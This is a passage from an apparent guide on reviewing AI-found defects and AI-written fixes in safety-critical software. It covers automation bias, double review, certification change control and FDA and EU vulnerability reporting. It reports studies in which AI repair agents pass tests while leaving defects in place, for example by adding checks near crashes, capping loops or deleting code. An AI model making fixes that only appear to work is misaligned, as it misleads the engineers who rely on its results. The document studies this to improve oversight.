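| Reads the most hazardous components first | 80 | 24 | 12, in the least hazardous components | 0 |
| Reads a random 40 and closes the rest | 40 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| Reads findings with a test and closes the rest | 29 | 25 | 0 | 11 |
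| Reads what the second model accepts and closes the rest | 49 | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| Reads what the second model accepts first and closes nothing unread | 80 | 34 | 2 | 0 |

Three of these arrangements empty the queue by closing reports of real defects that nobody has read. The second model loses the fewest, about four a week, or about 94 in half a year. In the last row, the same model only sets the order of review. Reviewers then spend their remaining time on the findings it rejected, and they see more real defects than under any other arrangement. The queue still grows by 40 findings a week, but only about two of those are real defects.

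A company can combine this with ranking, so that people read every finding in a highly critical component regardless of the second model's assessment. If the company lets a rule close findings in other components, the log should mark each one "closed unread" and name the rule, so that nobody mistakes the closure for an engineer's decision.

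## How well reviewers catch the tool's mistakes

In experiments, people who judge a case correctly on their own often misjudge it after an AI tool gives them a wrong answer. Most of this evidence comes from radiologists. There is less evidence on software engineers, and its clearest result is that a tool's findings draw their attention away from the rest of the code. A company that relies on human review should therefore measure whether it works.

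The underlying problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output or to stop looking for problems the automation hasn't flagged. Psychologists were studying it long before language models existed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that users acted on incorrect advice from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems failed to flag. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable, so an error rate measured in one job is a poor guide to the rate in another.

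### Experiments with developers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to reviewing an AI tool's findings. In it, 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted issues, from misleading comments to logic errors. The developers had no help with a third of the reviews, started another third from a review by ChatGPT, and started the rest from a review that listed every planted issue and that the researchers presented as AI output.

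| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added very little to them. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT reported and focused mostly on the lines it had flagged. The AI review made no statistically significant difference to how long the developers took or how confident they were in their work.

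There were only 24 reviews in each group, the programs were short and unfamiliar, and the model was GPT-4. A current model would list more real defects. But the last column suggests that reviewers mostly keep to the list even when it is excellent, which is dangerous if the tool has missed a defect.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code change that was either right or wrong. Participants accepted wrong changes more often when the code was complex. Labeling the change as the work of a person or an AI made no detectable difference. Telling reviewers that a finding comes from an AI may therefore not make them more critical of it.

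Labelling code "AI-generated" can make reviewers slower. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reading human-written code that was sometimes labelled "AI-generated". The practitioners looked at code with the label for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex. Their scanning pattern, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers did not score how many faults the practitioners found.

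None of these experiments measured how often engineers confirm false findings or dismiss real ones in safety-critical code. The 10% error rate in the brake controller example is therefore an assumption that each company has to replace with a figure for its own reviewers.

### Radiologists who receive wrong AI results

Radiologists do a comparable job when they search images for abnormalities while software marks suspicious areas. Their error rates are better known than those of software defect reviewers because researchers can compare radiologists' answers with a later diagnosis.

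In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. They had no AI the first time, and the other three times they saw results invented by the researchers, which labelled four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". The radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time without AI and 21% to 33% of the time with the wrong result. They recommended unnecessary follow-up for the eight healthy patients 51% of the time without AI and 80% to 86% of the time with the wrong result. The percentages are rough because there were so few readers and planted errors, but both kinds of mistake clearly became more common.

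An earlier mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, found the same effect with older software. Of the cancers the software missed, readers working without it detected 46% and readers using it detected 21%.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against the tool's mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a mammography experiment in which readers were about 80% accurate when the software's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced readers and 46% for very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for bulges in brain arteries. The three least experienced rated 63% of the falsely flagged places as clearly normal without AI,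 but only 23% with it. The three most experienced rated 63% as clearly normal both with and without AI.

Even so, people can do better with a tool than without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. The experiments with planted errors show what happens when the tool is wrong, while the trial's results also include cases where it was right. A company needs both kinds of evidence, because a tool can improve the average result and still make certain dangerous mistakes more likely.

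The direction of these results probably transfers to software, but the percentages don't. An engineer spends perhaps 15 minutes on a finding and can often run a test, whereas a radiologist may decide within seconds and has no such test. Engineers are therefore likely to accept fewer false alarms, provided they run the test. They have no such advantage with code the tool did not flag, because there is no reported fault to test, so they could miss defects there as the radiologists missed cancers. Language models also add a fluent explanation, while the tools in these experiments gave only a word, a score or a mark on the image.

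### Four ways a review fails, and how the records show it

A reviewer can accept a false alarm, dismiss a real defect after seeing many false alarms, neglect the code that the tool did not flag, or sign without looking. These failures need different remedies, so it is useful to tell them apart. The signs below are proposals based on the experiments:

| Failure | Time spent | Agreement with the tool | Defects found later |
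|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false alarm | Often normal | High, even on findings known to be false | None, but developers close problem reports because nothing was wrong |
| Dismissing a real defect after many false alarms | Shorter after a run of false alarms | Falls, although the tool's precision has not changed | They match findings that somebody dismissed |
| Neglecting unflagged code | Normal for findings, short for functions without one | Shows nothing | The tool had reported nothing there |
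| Signing without looking | Seconds, or many signatures within minutes | Close to 100%, or close to zero if the habit is to dismiss | They match dismissed findings and unflagged code alike |

**Agreement rate.** A small difference in overall agreement rate can hide a large difference in how many of the tool's mistakes reviewers catch. If 90 of a tool's 100 findings are real, a perfect reviewer agrees with 90, while a reviewer who confirms everything agrees with 100 and accepts every false alarm. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses a better measure, which is how often people agree with the AI when it is wrong. The perfect reviewer scores 0% and the other scores 100%. The company can calculate this measure only for findings whose true answer it knows.

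**Time spent.** Average review time is also ambiguous. In Kim and colleagues' study, radiologists were about a quarter faster with AI and detected more of the aneurysms. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers were no faster with AI and still kept to the flagged lines. A moderate drop in average time is therefore weak evidence of a problem. A 20-second decision on a finding that spans three files is much stronger evidence, especially if the review software shows that the engineer never opened two of them.

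Defects found later are the most convincing sign, but they may take years to appear. When the company checks whether the tool had reported such a defect, it should also record who dismissed the finding, if anyone, and why.

Users lose trust in a tool that often raises false alarms. In *Closing the Gap* (2024), 17 Microsoft developers tried an AI vulnerability detector called DeepVulGuard. They judged only 18% of the 51 alerts they discussed to be useful and free of significant problems, and 30% of the developers said that frequent false alarms had made them lose trust in the tool. One developer agreed that a vulnerability involving a file of secret keys was real but dismissed the warning because they didn't think anything could be done about it, whereas a safety record would have to keep that finding open.

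The record of findings can look perfect even when reviewers neglect the code that the tool did not flag. NVIDIA's argument for its requirements tool depends on reviewers avoiding this failure. To look for it, a company can use a measure from Tufano and colleagues and count the reviewers' own comments on places that the tool did not flag. If that number drops after the company introduces the tool, the reviewers are probably reading less of the unflagged code. Kim and colleagues' radiologists illustrate how this happens, as many trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss.

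More reviewers can start approving changes without examining them while the number of approvals stays the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Throughout the period, people other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level for these changes, and to 36% for changes made with AI. Cleaner code or larger changes could explain part of the decline, so a company that sees the same pattern should recheck a sample of approved changes before blaming anyone.

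### Which countermeasures help

Having reviewers judge the code before they see the tool's verdict is the best-supported measure, although the support is indirect. Tufano and colleagues recommend using an AI review only after the manual one, but they did not test that order. It at least ensures that somebody has looked at the code without the tool's influence. It also adds data to the company's running estimate of the tool's recall, but it saves no reviewing time.

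People may still abandon a correct first judgement. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and then chose again. When they had been right and the AI gave a wrong suggestion with a text explanation, participants without AI experience switched to the wrong answer in 73% of cases, compared with 37% for those with experience. The task was not code review, but the result is a good reason to require reviewers to cite new evidence, such as a line of code or a test, before changing a first judgement.

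Reviewers also need to feel free to disagree with the tool on the record. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists followed the AI's false "abnormal" results more often when they believed the hospital would keep those results (86% against 80%). Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel bound to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A safety project can't delete the tool's findings, but its managers can make clear that a well-argued dismissal won't count against the engineer.

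Planted findings are the only direct way to measure how reviewers handle the tool's mistakes, because the company already knows the right answers. They should include false alarms with convincing explanations and real defects with explanations that make them seem less serious. Someone outside the review team needs to keep the list of planted findings and withdraw each one before it reaches a problem report. That person can also test whether reviewers neglect unflagged code by planting a defect in a separate copy of the code and leaving it out of the tool's findings.

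Measuring a low error rate takes many planted findings. In the brake controller example, a single reviewer is worth having only if they wrongly dismiss less than about 4.7% of real defects. To show this with 95% confidence, a reviewer would have to confirm 63 planted real defects without a mistake. At one a week, that takes more than 14 months. Three reviewers could reach the total in five months by pooling their results, but one weak reviewer might go unnoticed in the pooled figure.

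Planting too many false findings can distort the review. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Without AI, the radiologists caught 81% of the cancers, while the original screeners had caught 61% of the same ones. But they also recalled 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2% at the original screening. The researchers think the radiologists had sensed how common cancer was in the set. If a company plants many false findings, its engineers could similarly become too ready to dismiss real ones. Planted findings should therefore be rare and roughly match the usual mix.

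**Workload limits** have some support, but none of these experiments shows how many findings a day are too many. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and the experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that complex code needs more generous limits. A cautious start would be two hours a day, or about eight findings at 15 minutes each. The company can then check whether mistakes on planted findings cluster late in a session. Two reviewers should also go through the same material in different orders, because Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first.

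**Rotation** has the weakest evidence. The best argument for it is that people may lose the skill of finding defects unaided. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had begun routinely using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline. It would still be sensible to have every engineer regularly review some code without the tool. Rotating critical findings to people who are new to the code is riskier, since inexperienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead.

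Training alone does not ensure that people catch wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which such advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy, and the imaging guidelines mention clinicians who followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Both results fit EASA's warning that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer is valuable to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. In the brake controller example, each reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of real defects. If both must agree to dismiss a finding, the company loses 1% of the defects when they judge independently and 5% when the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes. In general:

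Share of real defects lost = first reviewer's error rate × share of those errors that the second repeats

If the error rate is 10%, the second reviewer must repeat fewer than 47% of the first reviewer's errors to stay below the brake controller's threshold.

Keeping the reviewers apart doesn't guarantee the 1%, because some findings are hard for everybody. Suppose a tool reports 1,000 real defects, of which 800 are easy to judge and 200 are hard. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, each makes 100 mistakes (20 + 80). But both dismiss the same 800 × 0.025² + 200 × 0.4², or about 33 defects, even if they never speak to each other.

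| How the second reviewer works | Real defects lost out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Separately, with all findings equally hard | 10 |
| Separately, with 200 hard findings | About 33 |
| Repeats half of the first reviewer's mistakes | 50 |
| Signs whatever the first reviewer decided | 100 |

The company can reduce the overlap by having the reviewers use different methods. For example, one could trace the code by hand while the other tries to make it fail in a test.

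Reviewers who work separately can also make the same mistakes because they have seen the same AI output. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. If either found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided. This process caught 307 of 379 cancers without AI and 284 when everyone could see the AI's score. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124. Double reading did not prevent the drop in cancers caught, though the design can't show how much of it came from sharing a tool.

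The discussions did little good. Without AI, they dropped 11 of the 318 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged, but cleared only 2 healthy women. With AI, they also dropped 11 cancers and cleared 4 healthy women. The balance would be better in a queue of mostly false alarms. But when two engineers disagree about a finding in critical software, dismissing it in a meeting should require new evidence.

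Using a language model as the second reviewer is cheaper, but it can dismiss many real defects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) tested AI filters on 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. Two systems that let GPT-5.5 make the final decision dismissed 14 and 18 of the 40 bugs. A third, EVIDENT, had the model build a test program for each warning and relied on the result. It dismissed none of the bugs and still removed 102 of the false alarms, compared with 127 and 124 for the other two. This strongly supports relying on test results rather than the model's judgment, although with a sample of only 40 bugs, the true rate at which EVIDENT dismisses real bugs could be as high as 7%.

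Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a real vulnerability in the colour-management library lcms2 that every AI reviewer rejected before a person reinstated it. *Trusting the Tool* found that models challenge false alarms far more often than false assurances, such as a claim that the code already guards against a fault. A wrong dismissal often depends on such a claim. A company that uses a model to recheck dismissals should therefore give it the code and the finding but withhold the first reviewer's reason for the dismissal.

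## From a confirmed finding to a released fix

A confirmed finding must go through change control before it becomes a released fix, and the rules are the same whether a tester, a customer or an AI tool found the defect. The rules are strict because a repair can introduce a new defect. The FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after its first release. These figures are old and don't show what share of changes go wrong, but they are a good reason not to rush even a small repair.

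### The steps and who approves them

The table shows where the steps appear in DO-178C (2011), ISO 26262-8 (2018) and IEC 62304 (2006, with its 2015 amendment).

| Step | DO-178C | ISO 26262-8 | IEC 62304 | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the problem | 7.2.3 | 8.4.2, as a change request | 9.1 | No |
| Analyse the impact | 7.2.5 | 8.4.3 | 6.2.3, 7.4, 9.2 | Part of the next step |
| Approve the change | 7.2.5 | 8.4.4 | 6.2.4, 8.2.1 | Yes |
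| Make the change | 7.2.4 | 8.4.5 | 8.2.2 | No |
| Verify it and run regression tests | 6.2, Annex A | Clause 9 | 5.7.3, 8.2.3 | Yes |
| Close the problem report | 7.2.3 | 8.4.5 | 9.7 | Yes |
| Release the software | 7.2.7, 8.3 | In part 2, clause 6 | 5.8, 6.3.2 | Yes |

The standards mostly refer to approval or review, which companies usually record as a signature. An AI tool can open the problem report and draft the impact analysis, but it can't make the decisions marked "yes". Under ISO 26262-8, authorised people decide on change requests, and under IEC 62304, a manufacturer may change a controlled item only in response to an approved request.

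In the brake controller record shown earlier, the software divides by wheel speed, and a failed sensor can report zero while the car is moving. A check for zero would prevent the division by zero, but the impact analysis must also establish what the software should do instead. It could use the last valid speed, which becomes less accurate as the car slows, or estimate the speed from the other wheels. If the requirements don't cover this case, the repair starts with a new requirement, which a safety engineer has to help write. The analysis also lists the affected callers, product variants, tests and hazards.

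Under DO-178C, the developer then repeats the life cycle processes, starting with the first one whose results the change affects. A new requirement therefore needs a review, then design and code reviews and new tests. The integrity level doesn't depend on the size of the repair, so a one-line change to ASIL D software gets ASIL D verification, and a one-line change to level A aircraft software still gets an independent code check.

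The test that reproduced the fault should now pass, and the tester should also recheck the related finding on the same line. Regression testing then reruns existing tests to check whether the change has damaged anything else. The FDA warns that "seemingly insignificant changes" can cause very significant problems elsewhere in a program, so the tests should cover more than the edited function.

### Leaving a known defect in place

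An aircraft can get its approval with known software defects, provided the applicant accounts for each one. The FAA's guidance, AC 20-189, calls a problem report "open" if it has not reached the closed state by the time of approval. The guidance covers electronic systems that could contribute to a catastrophic, hazardous or major failure condition, and sorts open reports into at least four classes:

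| Class | Effect of the problem | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Could lead to a catastrophic, hazardous or major failure condition, or affect compliance with operating rules | A mitigation or justification that makes the safety effect acceptable; otherwise the applicant should resolve it before approval |
| Functional | Could affect a function, with a minor safety effect or none | The mitigations or justifications that keep the effect this small |
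| Process | A departure from the required process, with no possible effect on safety or function | What the departure was, and why it can't have such an effect |
| Life cycle data | A fault in a document or other project data | Why it can't affect safety or function |

For significant and functional problems, the applicant also has to find the underlying technical cause and report any limits on the equipment's use. The summary goes to the affected parties, and to the authority on request. A supplier who can't tell whether a problem is functional or significant, because that depends on the installation, should classify it as significant.

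EASA's *The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020), known as AMC 20-189, is the European counterpart. Neither document is mandatory, but EASA has to approve any alternative, which must ensure an equivalent level of safety.

This scheme is a problem for a company whose tool opens reports automatically. If 200 suspected defects are still waiting for a reviewer at approval, the company may have 200 open reports to classify. It can't honestly explain why a fault has no safety effect if nobody has examined it. Keeping suspected defects in a separate list makes the main list easier to read, but this would be hard to defend if the separate list contained unread findings about flight controls. The safest course is to decide on every finding in the covered software before approval and treat any still undecided as significant, as a supplier would.

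Clause 5.8 of IEC 62304 similarly requires device makers to document the known defects that remain at release and, for class B and C software, to evaluate whether these create an unacceptable risk. ISO 26262-8 has no equivalent of the four classes, but the people who decide on a change request can reject or postpone it if they record the reason.

### When a device fix needs a new FDA submission

Many medical devices need FDA clearance before sale, through a submission called a 510(k). FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) treats every bug fix or patch as a design change, which the manufacturer has to review and approve. Only some of these changes need a new 510(k). The guidance predates the current Part 820, so the duty to review and approve now comes through ISO 13485. The decision depends on four questions, which the manufacturer answers in order:

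| Question | If yes |
|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device? | Document it |
| Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA last cleared? | Document it |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing controls don't deal with, or require a new or altered control to prevent such harm? | A new 510(k) is likely |
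| Could it significantly affect the device's clinical function or performance? | A new 510(k) is likely |

If every answer is no, the manufacturer documents its reasoning and files it.

Whether a fix needs a new submission can therefore depend on whether the defect is in the code or in the requirements. Suppose an infusion pump's specification requires it to round doses to 0.1 millilitres, but the code rounds them to whole millilitres. Correcting the code returns the pump to its cleared specification, so the fix is unlikely to need a new submission. If the specification instead omits what the pump should do when two sensors disagree, the manufacturer may have to add an alarm. The alarm would be a new control against serious harm, so it probably would need a submission. The manufacturer would also have to check the FDA's separate guidance for infusion pumps.

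Manufacturers that use AI tools may also put more fixes into each release. The FDA wants them to assess simultaneous changes separately and together, and to compare the result with the device it last cleared, not with the previous release. Thirty small fixes could therefore require a submission even if none would alone. If a submission is necessary, the manufacturer can't distribute the changed device until the FDA clears it, but can release independent fixes that don't need clearance.

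### When the tool also writes the fix

A tool that writes repairs can introduce a new defect into the product, so it falls into a stricter tool class. This is T3 under IEC 61508 and, if nobody verifies the repairs, up to TQL-1 in aviation. Under ISO 26262, the company must include faulty repairs among the tool errors it considers.

Human review works better for fixes than for missed defects, because a reviewer can read every line of a fix. But the reviewer has to do more than confirm that the failing test now passes, because AI-written fixes often pass tests and are still wrong.

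*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 vulnerabilities to repair in C and C++ programs. The three best agents stopped over 97% of the original crashes. The researchers then tried other inputs that triggered the same vulnerability, ran the projects' own tests, and compared each repaired program's output on normal inputs with that of a correctly repaired version. Only 57% to 59% of the repairs passed all three checks, so about two in five of the repairs that stopped the original crash were wrong.

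The vulnerabilities were harder than average because the researchers chose cases where the correct repair lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Other studies found lower or similar rates. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition in which AI systems found and repaired planted vulnerabilities, and tested two general repair agents on the same material. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three AI systems repairing ordinary bugs.

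| Source | What the repairs had passed | Share that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* | The benchmark's tests | 7.8% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, two of the more accurate competition systems | The system's own checks before submission | 16% and 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | All automatic checks | 38% (20 of 53) |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiRetrieval | All automatic checks | 46% (26 of 57) |
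| Shen and colleagues, three best agents | The original crash test | 39% to 42% |

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) instead measured whether maintainers would merge AI-written changes. Four maintainers of open-source Python projects reviewed 296 of these changes without knowing who or what had written them. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, after an adjustment for how often the maintainers rejected human changes that their projects had accepted. Some rejections were only about code quality, so this isn't a rate of wrong fixes. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

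People write faulty repairs too. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one. If 40% of an AI tool's test-passing repairs were wrong, reviewers would have to catch about 80% of the wrong ones to bring the share of wrong repairs among those they accept down to 12%, even if they rejected no correct ones.

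### How to review an AI-written fix

The most common mistake in Shen and colleagues' test was stopping a crash without fixing its cause. Of the 81 repairs by OpenAI's Codex that prevented the original crash but failed later validation, 41 only added a check near the crash. In one example from an earlier benchmark, a program that runs Ruby code crashed because its compiler had packed a function's arguments wrongly. An agent added a check where the crash occurred, but similar operations on arrays still crashed, and some inputs that didn't crash gave wrong results.

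Some repairs would be particularly dangerous in a controller. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that limited the number of repetitions in an endless loop instead of correcting it. A brake controller repaired this way might act on an unfinished calculation. In Shen and colleagues' test, one agent prevented a crash by deleting a whole block of code that extracted data about encrypted connections. A similar repair to a brake controller might delete the wheel speed calculation to prevent a division by zero.

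The reviewer should therefore write down the cause of the defect before opening the proposed repair, then check whether the repair removes that cause. Several inputs should trigger the fault in the old version, and none of them should trigger it in the new one. Somebody should also run both versions on normal inputs and explain every difference in output. When Shen and colleagues left out their comparison of outputs, the agents' apparent success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. They manually reviewed the 18 Codex repairs that had failed only this comparison, and all 18 were wrong.

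The comparison used a correct repair as the reference, which a company won't have for a new defect. Comparing the repair with the old version of the software is a weaker check, because a good repair may be meant to change the output. The tests also missed some incomplete repairs, since about 7% of the Codex repairs that passed every check still left part of the defect's cause in place.

Somebody other than the model should write or check the tests. If the same model finds the defect, writes the repair and writes the test, one misunderstanding can affect all three. For the same reason, the engineer who asked the model for the repair should count as the repair's developer, and somebody else should do the independent review.

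### When delay is itself a hazard

A security defect in a product already in use may get more dangerous during a thorough review. Palo Alto Networks puts the industry average for deploying a patch at 55 days, according to Help Net Security. That is a vendor's estimate for software in general, and patching a train controller or an infusion pump could easily take longer, since the manufacturer has to verify the fix and a technician may have to install it.

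Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the code that was fixed. Help Net Security gives no measured time for this work, but the working attacks that OpenAI's agents produced for the Linux kernel suggest that it is getting faster. So any unpatched device may be at greater risk after the fix is released than before.

*AI helps find major security bug in Java*, by Volz and Freedman, reports that the start-up Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java, which hospitals and the aviation industry use widely. Oracle released a patch on 17 November 2026, the day Calif made the discovery public. A manufacturer with an affected version of Java in its product would have had to start its impact analysis that day, when attackers could also start studying the patch.

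### Reporting deadlines in Europe

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report two kinds of event: vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
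| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | Within a month |

The manufacturer reports once, through a single platform that sends the report to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that the duty also covers products already on the market, although most of the Act's other obligations apply only from 11 December 2027.

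Most AI-reported defects don't trigger these deadlines. TechTarget notes that routine bugs and vulnerabilities that a manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them are exempt. But if attackers start exploiting a flaw that is still in the review queue, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send a warning about a finding its engineers may never have read. It should be able to search its unreviewed findings by component to check quickly whether the tool has already reported the flaw.

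The Act applies to products whose expected use includes a data connection, so it covers a typical networked industrial controller. It excludes medical devices, motor vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules and certified aviation products, all of which have their own rules (European Union, 2024). Vehicle type approval, for example, includes United Nations requirements on cybersecurity and software updates, according to Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act still covers vehicle systems sold separately, outside type approval. In the United States, aircraft manufacturers report certain failures, malfunctions and defects under 14 CFR 21.3, which the FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010) explains.

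The same flaw can therefore create different duties in different products. If an industrial controller and an infusion pump share vulnerable network software, such as the stacks Forescout studied, the Act's deadlines apply only to the controller.

### What the FDA expects for device vulnerabilities

In its 2016 guidance on cybersecurity after a device reaches the market, the FDA asks manufacturers to decide whether the risk of patient harm from each vulnerability is controlled (acceptably low) or uncontrolled. They judge this from how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability and how badly it could hurt a patient. If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can usually treat the fix as a routine update and doesn't have to report it as a correction.

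An uncontrolled risk normally requires a report under 21 CFR Part 806. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce this if the manufacturer meets four conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events linked to the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it informs customers, identifies interim protections and plans a permanent remedy.
- Within 60 days of learning of it, it validates a fix and distributes it, and follows up with users afterwards as needed.
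- It belongs to an organisation that shares information about device vulnerabilities and gives that organisation its customer notices.

The guidance doesn't specify whether a manufacturer "learns" of a vulnerability when an AI tool reports it or when an engineer confirms it. But it defines a "cybersecurity signal" as any information that indicates a potential vulnerability, including information from internal investigations, and an AI finding fits that definition. In the earlier example of a growing queue, a new finding waited 13 weeks (91 days) for a reviewer, so both deadlines could pass before anyone read it. Security findings about devices in use need a separate, faster queue.

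Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires makers of connected devices to have a plan, before they get approval, for handling vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. According to Censinet's *FDA IoT Cybersecurity 2026 Updates Explained*, the plan must include a regular update cycle and a faster one for critical vulnerabilities.

### Interim measures and permanent changes

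A company can often reduce the danger without changing the code. The FDA calls such a measure a compensating control. In its example, an intruder could reach a device through a hospital's network. The manufacturer determines that the device works safely without that network and tells the hospital how to block access.

An example with invented figures shows why this can be better than either rushing or waiting. Full verification of a fix takes 20 days, while a quick fix is available immediately. The quick fix has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident, and the verified fix a 1% chance. Isolating the device prevents 90% of attacks during the wait. Adding the risk from the fix to the risk of a harmful attack gives roughly:

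| Chance of a harmful attack | Quick fix now | Wait for full verification | Isolate, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a day | 5% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% a day | 5% | 10.5% | 2% |

Waiting is safer than the quick fix at the lower attack rate but riskier at the higher one. Isolation has the lowest risk at both rates, as long as it does little harm itself. At the lower rate, it stops being worthwhile if it adds more than 1.8 percentage points of risk, for example because nurses no longer receive the pump's alarms at their desk.

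This matches the FDA's condition that an interim control should not threaten the device's safe operation more than the vulnerability itself does. The following table proposes which measures a company could take once an engineer considers a finding plausible, but before the full review is complete:

| Measure | Before full review? | What it risks in a device in use |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users | Yes | Staff may overlook the warning or stop using a device they need |
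| Isolate the device from the network | Yes, if the hazard analysis shows that it works safely alone | Remote alarms, treatment records and updates may stop |
| Disable a function through an existing setting | Only after a safety engineer checks what depends on it | The function may protect against another hazard |
| Take the device out of service | Only if a replacement is available or continued use is more dangerous | A patient may go without treatment |
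| Install a temporary patch | No, because it changes the code | It may hide the fault or stop the software |
| Install the permanent fix | No | A mistake may reach every device at once |

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair*, are more favourable to temporary patches. They argue that an incomplete automatic repair can prevent attacks while developers turn it into a proper one. That may be reasonable for ordinary software, but one of their examples shows the danger for a device. A patch that the repair tool VulnFix produced for an audio library detected the dangerous condition as well as the human patch did, but then ended the program. If a patch ended the program running an infusion pump, the pump could stop delivering a drug.

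A person should approve every interim measure, including those the table allows before full review. Staff can reconnect a pump in a minute, but they can't undo the harm to a patient whose alarm nobody heard while the pump was disconnected. An AI tool may recommend isolating a device, but it should not be able to do so itself while the device is treating someone.

The FDA also advises manufacturers to consider how much expertise users need to apply a measure. A large hospital may have network engineers who can isolate 300 pumps in an afternoon, while a small clinic may have nobody with the skills to do it. The manufacturer should tell both what the vulnerability could do, how to reduce the risk for now and that it is working on a fix. It should also give each measure an owner and a review date. If a measure is permanent, the manufacturer has to show that it keeps the risk acceptable, because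 the defect is still in the device.
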